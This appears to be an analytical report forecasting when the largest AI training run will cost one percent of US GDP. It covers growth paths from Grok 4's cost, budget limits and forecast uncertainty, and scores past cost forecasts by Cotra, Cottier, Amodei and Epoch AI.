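| Path from Grok 4 | Cost at the start of 2030 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 OOM per year throughout | $25 billion | late 2032 |
| 0.38 to the end of 2028, then 70 percent a year | $18 billion | 2035 |
| Damped, growth halves every 10 years | $14 billion | late 2035 |
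| 0.38 to the end of 2028, then 20 percent a year | $13 billion | 2047 |
| Damped, growth halves every 5 years | $9 billion | never |
| 0.2 OOM per year throughout | $4 billion | 2039 |
| Doubling every two years | $2 billion | early 2044 |

A higher cost in 2030 doesn't always mean an earlier crossing. A constant growth rate of 0.2 gives a run of only $4 billion in 2030, but it leads to a crossing eight years earlier than a path that reaches $13 billion by then. A run of $13 billion or $14 billion in 2030 would fit a crossing in either 2035 or 2047, and the uncertainty in any one cost estimate is much larger than that $1 billion difference. Even perfect cost records up to 2030 would do little to narrow the date unless they also showed how fast growth was falling.

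The two-phase and mildly damped paths look the most realistic for the next few years, because developers' budgets are growing too fast for a constant 0.2. Choosing between the paths is harder for later years, when the size of the economy is a more useful guide than past growth rates.

### Checking the crossing against budgets

A crossing date is plausible only if some developer could afford the run by then. If a $305 billion run accounts for a tenth of the developer's R&D compute spending, that spending has to be about $3 trillion a year, or 10 percent of US GDP. If the run's share is 22.6 percent, as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax, the developer still has to spend $1.35 trillion a year, more than 4 percent of GDP.

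Both figures are probably too low. The shares cover all of a company's final runs in a year, so the largest run alone took a smaller share. They also leave out the chips that serve customers. If R&D takes half of a developer's compute budget, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the whole budget would have to be about $6 trillion.

Present budgets are far below the $3 trillion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's longer-term plans, and even if Anthropic spent that entire sum in one year, it would be less than a fifth of the $3 trillion. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D, its R&D compute spending would have to grow by 72 percent a year to reach $3 trillion by 2035, or 45 percent a year to reach it by mid-2039.

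The two-phase paths imply implausibly high industry spending. They apply the industry's growth rate to the cost of a run after 2028, which assumes that the run's share of industry spending stays constant. If the industry's capital expenditure grows by 70 percent a year from about $1 trillion in 2026, it will be nearly $3 trillion in 2028, and a $10.5 billion run will be less than 0.4 percent of it. At that share, the industry would have to spend about $84 trillion a year, around two and a half times today's US GDP, before one run cost $305 billion. Slower growth in the second phase would delay that total until the 2040s but not reduce it.

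Unless the largest run takes a bigger share of the industry's spending, its cost won't reach one percent of GDP in an economy like today's. The run's cost as a share of GDP is the product of three percentages. The table treats a year's capital expenditure as equal to a year's compute costs, which is roughly right once growth has slowed.

| Case | Industry spending, share of US GDP | One developer's share of it | Final run's share of the developer's budget | Cost, share of US GDP |
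|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2026, all final runs together | 3% | 5% | 5% | 0.0075% |
| Today's industry, extreme concentration | 3% | 67% | 50% | 1% |
| Industry at the level of the 1870 railroad boom | 6% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Transformed economy, ordinary run | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The first row assumes that final runs take the same share of OpenAI's budget as in 2025.

Run length rules out some combinations. A run that occupies all of a developer's chips for four months uses about a third of the year's compute, so it can't take more than a third of the year's budget. The case with today's industry needs a six-month run on two-thirds of the world's AI hardware, with none of it left for customers or experiments. A government might order that in an emergency, but no company could afford it.

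In the railroad case, industry spending only has to double relative to GDP, but one developer's share of that spending has to rise tenfold, and the share of its budget that goes to the final run has to rise almost sevenfold. Reaching the threshold would then mostly require concentrating existing resources, which depends more on mergers, rental deals and decisions by a few executives than on any trend in cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that developers kept adding hardware while the growth of training runs slowed, so they have more compute relative to the size of a run and could return to larger runs quickly. They would also need a reason to do so, such as evidence that one enormous run produces a much better model than the same money spent on experiments and reinforcement learning.

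In the transformed economy, a developer can keep dividing its budget much as OpenAI did in 2024, but AI revenue has to grow enough to support spending of 20 percent of GDP. Only the upper part of Wachter and Wachter's range for AI's share of the economy could plausibly support that much spending.

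## Stating the uncertainty in the date

Starting from Grok 4's cost, training costs could reach one percent of GDP in 2032, in 2047 or never, depending on how growth slows. A range of dates therefore describes the forecast better than a single year. The range is easy to miscalculate because the date is much more uncertain on the late side than on the early side.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of training costs. In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier gave 90 percent intervals of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year for growth and $55 million to $1.5 billion for the starting cost in 2025. Varying only the growth rate gives dates from 2034 to 2053. Varying only the starting cost, with growth fixed at 0.2 OOM per year, gives 2036 to 2043. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 3 percent of GDP delays the date by a little over four years.

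### Why the late side is longer

The wait until the crossing is the gap between the cost of the most expensive training run and one percent of GDP, divided by the growth rate, so a low growth rate gives a long wait. The gap is 2.79 orders of magnitude both in Cottier's best guess ($380 million to $233 billion) and when starting from Grok 4 ($490 million to $305 billion).

Suppose a forecaster considers growth rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 OOM per year equally likely. The most expensive training run would then reach one percent of GDP in 27.9, 14.0 or 9.3 years, respectively. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the date forward by less than five years, but lowering it to 0.1 delays the date by about 14 years.

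The average of the three waits is 17.1 years, while the average growth rate gives a wait of only 14.0. As long as every possible rate is positive, uncertainty about growth always makes the mean date later than the date for the mean rate. If *s* is the standard deviation of the growth rate and is small compared with *g*, then

mean wait ≈ (gap ÷ *g*) × (1 + (*s* ÷ *g*)²)

so doubling the uncertainty about growth roughly quadruples the extra delay. The median doesn't have this problem. Half of the possible rates are faster than the median rate and half are slower, so the median wait is simply the wait at the median rate, 14.0 years.

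Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* shows the same lopsidedness in 10,000 simulated paths for the computation, rather than the cost, of the largest run. The paths varied in their growth rate and in the date when fast growth ends. They reached the middle one of Cotra's biological anchors in August 2046, with a 95 percent interval from June 2039 to July 2060. The interval extends about seven years before August 2046 and 14 years after it.

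### When growth might be zero

The mean wait in the example is finite because the slowest rate is 0.1 OOM per year. It would be infinite under a continuous distribution of rates that extends to zero. A rate of 0.01 gives a wait of 279 years, and 0.001 gives 2,790. Rates around 0.001 are about a tenth as likely as rates around 0.01, because they cover a tenth of the range, but their waits are ten times as long. Each tenfold reduction in the rate therefore adds about the same amount to the mean, so the total grows without limit as rates approach zero.

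Negative rates cause a different error. If costs shrink by 0.05 OOM per year, the formula gives a wait of minus 56 years and a crossing in 1969, although costs on this path never reach the threshold. A simulation that sorts its results by date would treat these paths as the earliest crossings.

Even a small chance of a rate near or below zero can make the mean vary a lot from one simulation to the next. In 10,000 draws, a normal distribution with a 90 percent interval of 0.1 to 0.3 produces a negative rate about five times and a wait of more than 100 years about 18 times.

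Cottier ran into this problem when he calculated dates from his historical growth rates, which he had combined as normal distributions. Normal distributions have no lower limit, and he got "nonsensical results", such as predictions of 100 years. A wait of 100 years is not nonsensical in itself, though, because the formula should give that answer if costs grow by a little under 7 percent a year, which is still faster than the economy normally grows.

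### How Cottier got 2033 to 2062

Cottier worked around the problem by using only the two ends of his growth interval. He fixed growth at 0.1 OOM per year and took the late end of the resulting dates, then fixed it at 0.3 and took the early end. The starting cost still varied in both calculations, so each end of his interval combines an extreme growth rate with an extreme starting cost:

late end: 2025 + log10($233 billion ÷ $55 million) ÷ 0.1 = 2025 + 36.3 ≈ 2061

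early end: 2025 + log10($233 billion ÷ $1.5 billion) ÷ 0.3 = 2025 + 7.3 ≈ 2032

This explains most of the difference between his published interval and the 2034 to 2053 interval from varying growth alone. The low starting cost moves the late end eight years later, while the high one moves the early end only two years earlier.

The published dates are still about a year later than these, probably for the same reason that his central date was. If the forecast effectively starts from a median of $240 million, with an interval of $48 million to $1.2 billion, the two calculations give 2061.9 and 2032.6, which round to the published 2062 and 2033.

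Cottier warned that his method may make the intervals too wide. If errors in the starting cost and the growth rate are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both values fall below their intervals. Drawing both from bell curves, with the cost on a logarithmic scale and a median starting cost of $240 million, gives a 90 percent interval of about 2034 to 2056. On these assumptions, the published interval ends about six years too late and covers about 96 percent of the possible dates.

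That makes it too wide for the uncertainties he included. But he left out others, such as random variation in future growth and the possibility that costs never reach the threshold, so the extra width may do more good than harm.

### The chance of never crossing

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they predict an event that some patients will never have. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) models a patient's health as a random walk, which moves in random steps around an average drift. The event happens when health first reaches a threshold. If the drift is away from the threshold, the event may never happen, and the paper calls the probability that it never does the "cure rate".

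The same formula works for training costs. If costs shrink on average by *d* OOM per year, and random shocks with a standard deviation of *K* OOM push them up or down each year, then

chance of never crossing = 1 − e^(−2 × gap × *d* ÷ *K*²)

For example, if the cost of the largest run started at Grok 4's and fell by an average of 0.05 OOM (11 percent) per year, with yearly shocks of 0.3 OOM, the chance of never crossing would be about 95 percent. With no drift, the formula gives a chance of zero, because a random walk without drift eventually reaches any threshold. But the mean wait is infinite, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out, so the crossing could be too far away to matter.

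A forecaster doesn't know which way costs will drift in the long run. *The impact of population heterogeneity on the redundancy principle* (2026) analyses a comparable case, in which randomly moving particles don't all drift in the same direction. If some drift away from the target, a share of the particles never reaches it. Likewise, if costs never reach one percent of GDP in some of a forecaster's scenarios, the probabilities of all the possible crossing dates should add up to less than 100 percent.

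Costs are more likely to level off below one percent of GDP than to shrink for decades. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, which forecasts transformative AI, limits the cost of a training run. Epoch AI tentatively put the limit between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of world GDP, with 80 percent confidence. The median of the distribution it used is 0.14 percent, or about $170 billion in 2025.

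In that model, one percent of US GDP is about a quarter of a percent of world GDP. The ceiling is below that in about six out of ten draws, so if the US keeps its share of the world economy, the model implies that a run will probably never cost one percent of US GDP. The ceiling is only a guess, but the result shows that the chance of never reaching one percent can be too large to leave out of the forecast.

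### Errors that grow with the horizon

Extrapolating from Grok 4 using Cottier and colleagues' regression interval of 0.29 to 0.47 orders of magnitude per year gives dates from 2031 to 2035 for reaching one percent of GDP. This range covers only the uncertainty about past growth.

Forecasts can also be wrong because shocks to cost can persist. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost changes each year by an average rate plus a random shock, and the next change starts from the new level. In a regression on time, however, a shock lasts only one year and the cost then returns to the trend line.

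Their forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average past rate. Its error has two parts:

error = years ahead × error in the estimated rate + sum of future shocks

If the forecaster estimates the rate from *m* yearly changes, and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the rate, which adds up every year, so it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers a longer period than the record it is based on. If the forecaster also estimates *K* from the same data, the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3).

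Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from various past dates, using only the six years of data before each date. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to shocks that partly carry over into the next year. Using a longer record made the forecasts more accurate.

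To apply the formula to training costs, a forecaster needs a value for *K*, and there have been too few record-setting runs to measure it well. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs changed faster also had larger shocks, with a standard deviation of roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate. For growth of 0.38 OOM per year, that suggests shocks of about 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two. Using the nine yearly changes from 2016 to 2025, the typical error at the baseline crossing date, 7.35 years after Grok 4, is

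0.3 × √(7.35 + 7.35² ÷ 9) ≈ 1.1 OOM

When the baseline forecast reaches $305 billion, the actual cost could easily be higher or lower by a factor of 12. The 90 percent interval for the crossing date becomes roughly 2029 to 2041, three times as wide as the regression's interval. Shocks that carry over from year to year would widen it further.

### Where training costs differ

These numbers are only a rough guide, because training costs break several of the formula's assumptions.

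Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. The cost of the largest training run is more like a production figure, because it is a total that rises as developers buy more computation. Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely than unit cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They noted that a forecast of nuclear power based only on production would have been far more optimistic in 1980 than later.

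They also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster can't make that selection partway through a trend, because it depends on how the trend turns out, so errors for a new series may be larger.

The model assumes a constant average growth rate and shocks that are equally likely in both directions. If funding and hardware limits slow the growth of training costs, the errors will mostly be in one direction, with actual costs below the forecast. Farmer and Lafond included technologies whose trends changed abruptly, and found that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But none of those technologies had to take up a growing share of the economy for its trend to continue.

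Finally, their data are yearly, while the record training cost stays flat for months or years and then jumps.

Some evidence suggests that modeling the causes of growth would not narrow the range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on how much of a product companies had made, which is often considered a cause of falling costs. The forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate, and both kinds usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

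### Simulating the whole forecast

A forecaster can include all these uncertainties by simulating many possible futures:

1. Draw a starting cost on a logarithmic scale, allowing for undisclosed runs.
2. Draw a growth path instead of a single rate. It can include a period of fast growth, a date when that ends, a slower rate afterwards, a possible ceiling and yearly shocks.
3. Calculate one percent of GDP for each year of the path.
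4. Record the first year in which the cost reaches the threshold, or "not by 2100" if it never does.
5. Repeat several thousand times and count the results.

Drawing the inputs independently can produce futures that make no sense, such as one where AI transforms the economy but spending on AI barely grows. The starting cost and the growth rate are also linked. If an undisclosed run in mid-2025 cost ten times as much as Grok 4, then costs have grown about 0.11 OOM per year faster since 2016 than Grok 4's cost implies. Correcting both moves the baseline crossing to early 2029, a year earlier than correcting only the starting cost.

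This example shows how to report the results. It uses five of the ways training costs might grow from Grok 4's, with weights chosen only for illustration.

| Path from Grok 4 | Weight | Crossing | Chance of crossing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 OOM per year throughout | 15% | late 2032 | 15% |
| 0.38 to the end of 2028, then 70 percent a year | 30% | 2035 | 45% |
| 0.2 OOM per year throughout | 15% | 2039 | 60% |
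| 0.38 to the end of 2028, then 20 percent a year | 20% | 2047 | 80% |
| Levels off below the threshold | 20% | never | |

The median date is 2039, because the chance that the cost will have reached one percent of GDP first passes 50 percent in that year. There is no mean date, because on one path the cost never reaches one percent. Leaving out that path and scaling the other weights up to 100 percent would move the median to 2035, but that date assumes the cost will eventually reach one percent.

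Epoch AI's interactive model originally scaled its probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI to add up to 100 percent by the end of the century, which ruled out a later arrival or none at all. Epoch AI removed the scaling in January 2024, and the model then gave a 91 percent chance of arrival by 2100, leaving 9 percent for later or never.

The probabilities of crossing the threshold by years such as 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050 are more informative than the median date alone. They remain useful even if more than half of the simulated futures never reach the threshold. In that case the median is "never", although an early crossing may still be fairly likely.

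## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Nobody will be able to check the one percent forecasts for years, but each also implied what the largest run would cost at earlier dates, and some of those dates have passed.

### The largest run in 2025

Cotra in 2020 and Cottier in his 2023 report for Epoch AI both forecast how much the most expensive training run would cost at the start of 2025. Cottier gave separate figures for his naive extrapolation, his independent impression and his all-things-considered view.

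The natural comparison is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train. The forecasts are in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so Grok 4 cost roughly $400 million in 2020 dollars. It also came out half a year after the date of the forecasts, so each forecast needs another half-year of growth at its own rate. The table, in 2020 dollars, also extends the forecasts by one more year.

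| | Start of 2025 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Cottier, naive | $60 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Cottier, independent impression | $200 million | $280 million | $560 million |
| Cottier, all-things-considered | $380 million | $480 million | $760 million |
| Most expensive known run | $40 million (Llama 3.1) | $400 million (Grok 4) | $400 million (Grok 4) |

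The last row uses Epoch AI's table of training costs, in which the most expensive model released before 2025 is Meta's Llama 3.1.

Cottier's corrected forecasts for mid-2025 were clearly better than the naive one. The all-things-considered forecast was about 20 percent too high and the independent impression 30 percent too low, while the naive forecast was too low by a factor of four. If the $380 million is a mean and the median was about $240 million, the all-things-considered forecast falls to $300 million, still three-quarters of the actual cost.

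Cotra's forecast was three times too high. It was closer than Cottier's naive forecast, even though Cotra made it more than two years earlier, when GPT-3 was the largest language model. By Epoch AI's later estimates, Grok 4 cost about 250 times as much as GPT-3.

The naive forecast looks best at the start of 2025 only because the last row counts released models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 by then but didn't release it until February. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. If GPT-4.5 accounted for half of that, it cost about $200 million in 2020 dollars, which matches Cottier's independent impression.

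By mid-2026 the naive forecast's predicted cost had nearly reached that of Grok 4, which still held the record in the July data that Poleg charts. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September. The naive forecast is now the most accurate of the four if no developer has trained anything more expensive. But if a developer has spent $1 billion (about $800 million in 2020 dollars) on an undisclosed run, the all-things-considered forecast is the most accurate. Developers' budgets make the second case more likely.

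### Why the correction helped

Cottier thought his method underestimated the cost of the systems in his dataset, so he raised his estimates. Later estimates support his view for some of the systems, but not for the one his forecast started from.

Epoch AI's table puts the training cost of GPT-3 at $2 million and of Megatron-Turing NLG at $4 million, in 2023 dollars. Cottier's trend-price estimates were $700,000 and $2.1 million. After adjusting for inflation, Epoch's later figures are about 2.4 and 1.6 times as high as Cottier's, so his first doubling was about right for these two models, both trained on Nvidia chips.

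Cottier's estimates for Google's models needed little correction. The table gives $3 million for PaLM, slightly less than Cottier's $3.2 million. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further with only about 8 percent more computation, so the later method would also put Minerva close to Cottier's $3.27 million. Only the estimates based on cloud prices, which Google did not pay, are clearly higher, at $10 million to $25 million for Minerva.

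The naive forecast was too low mainly because it started from the wrong run. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, cost about nine times what Cottier's naive line gave for that month. The correction, which quadrupled Minerva's cost, made up for a little under half of this. By mid-2025 the known record was only four times the naive line, because the record had grown more slowly than 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. The correction therefore worked partly by luck, because it offset the omission of a run it was never meant to account for.

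Cottier was 70 percent confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million, and no later evidence contradicts this. He was also more than 60 percent confident that the record as of 2022 was below about $32 million, and more than 70 percent confident that Minerva held that record. Both 2022 judgements were wrong, the first narrowly and the second clearly, because GPT-4 cost about $34 million in 2020 dollars. Three judgements are too few to show whether he was overconfident, but both errors came from the same undisclosed run.

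### Growth since 2022

Growth from Minerva to Grok 4, with both costs in 2020 dollars, is 0.69 OOM per year, or nearly fivefold. This is far higher than any of Cottier's growth rates, mostly because of the jump in cost from Minerva to GPT-4, which finished training within two months of Minerva's publication. That jump reflects what the public knew in 2022 more than how fast developers raised their spending.

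GPT-4 is a better starting point because Epoch AI used similar methods to estimate its cost and Grok 4's. The answer still depends on which dates the forecaster uses.

| Measurement | OOM per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 4, by release date | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4, from the end of GPT-4's training | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 to the known record in July 2026 | 0.33 |

The second measurement is probably the fairest, because OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months after training it and xAI seems to have released Grok 4 much sooner. It matches the long-run rate that Cottier and colleagues found for top-ten models, and it almost matches the 0.39 that Cottier got in 2023 by combining his two historical rates. So far the record has grown faster than the 0.3 and 0.2 he got by reducing that figure.

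This counts only weakly against the cuts. For a model trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. If that interval applies to both GPT-4 and Grok 4 and the errors are independent, growth between their release dates could be between about 0.1 and 0.8 orders of magnitude per year. That range includes every rate Cottier considered.

More models would help, but few recent ones have cost estimates. Epoch AI's table contains 15 models released from GPT-4 onwards, and a line fitted to their costs rises by 0.68 orders of magnitude per year. Without Grok 4, the slope falls to 0.33. Grok 4 is the only model in the table released after August 2024, and the table includes no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic model.

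The record cost also rises in jumps. A calculation in June 2025 would have put growth since GPT-4 at 0.04 OOM per year, because the known record was still Llama 3.1's $50 million. A month later, Grok 4 raised that figure to 0.47. Long gaps between records have happened before. OpenAI Five's 2019 record of $4 million stood for nearly three years until GPT-3.5 exceeded it, and the next two models to set records, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came out 16 months apart. The lack of a new record since Grok 4 is therefore not much evidence of a slowdown either.

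One of Cottier's forecasts has already failed. His trend for large-scale systems implied that the record training cost would be only about $10 million at the start of 2025, but GPT-4 had passed that in 2022. The trend gave $80 million for a large-scale system in 2030, and Grok 4 cost five times that in 2025. The trend was wrong about how fast the largest runs were growing at the time, though it may still prove more useful for predicting long-term limits than the faster trend for all systems, as Cottier expected.

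The all-things-considered forecast is harder to prove wrong. Its growth rate of 0.2 OOM per year is an average that allows for a few years of faster growth, so the rise in the record training cost from 2022 to 2025 is consistent with it. Most of the slowdown that would delay the crossing to 2040 is still to come. Grok 4's cost was so close to the forecast that reaching $233 billion in 2040 would still require growth of about 0.2 OOM per year, the assumed rate.

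Over the next few years, cost alone will not show which of his three forecasts is most accurate. The naive forecast starts lower and grows faster than the other two, so all three reach about $1.4 billion, in 2020 dollars, in late 2027. At the start of 2030, the naive forecast is $15 billion, the independent impression is $6 billion and the all-things-considered view is $4 billion. Even then, a single cost estimate would only weakly favour one forecast over another, because it can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

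### Runs of $1 billion and $10 billion

Other forecasters predicted the year in which the cost of a training run would pass a round figure, or how much the largest run would cost at a given date.

| Forecast | Cost of the largest run | Best evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $450 million by the end of 2021 | The most expensive known model of 2021 cost $4 million |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Over $1 billion in 2024 | OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total |
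| Amodei, August 2023 | Perhaps $10 billion by 2025 | OpenAI's entire R&D compute in 2025 cost about $8 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | About $1 billion by the start of 2027 | The most expensive known run cost $490 million |
| Epoch AI's naive projection, 2024 | $140 billion by 2030 | The projection implies $2.7 billion in mid-2026 |

Lohn and Musser's figure was more than 100 times the known record cost. No known run cost that much until Grok 4, three and a half years later, and GPT-4 cost less than a tenth as much. Their argument that the trend behind the figure could not last still holds up, because record costs have since grown at about half that trend's rate or less.

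Amodei's predictions look too early, although that depends heavily on which costs he counted. Meyer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, at least 2.5 times the later estimate of its amortised cost. If Amodei's figures were similarly broad, his $1 billion model would have an amortised cost of about $400 million. His prediction would then be roughly half a year early, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

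Neither OpenAI nor Amodei's own company, which spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, could have done a training run with an amortised cost of $10 billion that year. The forecast was nearly right as the price of a cluster, since xAI's Colossus contained over $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. According to Cottier and colleagues, Amodei also spoke in April 2024 of runs costing up to $10 billion within two years. Such a run would take a fifth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, and nothing published suggests that any developer has attempted one.

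The 2024 forecast by Cottier and colleagues is the most careful of these, and its target date is a few weeks away. They multiplied GPT-4's cost of $40 million by 2.4 for each year and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model at the start of 2027 would cost about $1 billion. Grok 4 cost about 1.6 times the $300 million that this growth rate gives for mid-2025. By mid-2026 the projected cost had risen to more than $700 million, but Grok 4 was still the most expensive known model.

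OpenAI could probably have done a $1 billion training run in 2025 if it had wanted to. Transformer, an AI news site, notes that each earlier GPT release was about 100 times larger than the one before, and that continuing the pattern would have required 10^27 operations of pretraining for GPT-5. That is twice the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and would have cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its compute budget was more than doubling. The most obvious candidate for the first billion-dollar run therefore didn't become one because OpenAI chose to improve its models in a different way.

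Some developer has probably spent more than $1 billion on a single training run since then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The whole fleet could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about six days, and a tenth of the fleet could have supplied 1.5 times as many in three months. If final runs take 5 percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget, they cost $2.5 billion in total, and a single run would reach $1 billion if it took two-fifths of that. This is a reason to expect the forecast to come true, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it without chip-hours or a cost estimate for one of the newer models.

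Epoch AI's naive projection from 2024 is also above the cost of the most expensive known training run. At growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude (about 3.1-fold) a year, its projected $140 billion at the start of 2030 implies a cost of nearly $900 million in mid-2025, when Grok 4 cost $490 million. By mid-2026 the projected cost was more than five times that of Grok 4, which was still the most expensive known run. Costs would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach $140 billion by the start of 2030. Epoch AI now reports that training costs are rising at that rate, so the forecast could still prove right, but a year without a new known record makes that less likely.

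### Revenue and company spending

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

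Todd's own median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading AI companies, may instead prove too high. Epoch AI found that median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test where forecasters expected AI to score 62 percent and it scored 82 percent.

Cotra expected spending on computation to slow once a run cost around $1 billion, but it has not. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's spending on computation has grown by more than 0.6 OOM per year since 2023, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. That growth is faster than even the naive rate for a single run. However, known training runs have not grown as fast as these budgets, and a company can spend $40 billion a year without putting $1 billion into one run, so Cotra's condition may not have been tested properly yet.

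Todd attributes some of the low forecasts to a habit of compromising between trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Cottier made a similar compromise when he mixed 0.49 with 0.2. This has worked well so far for the known cost of the largest run, but it would have produced forecasts that were much too low for company budgets.

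The errors in the revenue forecasts affect the crossing date less than their size suggests. *AI 2027*'s revenue figure was too low by a factor of 1.7, or 0.23 OOM. If the estimate of a run's cost were too low by the same factor, correcting it would bring the crossing forward by about seven months at a growth rate of 0.38 OOM per year, or 14 months at 0.2.
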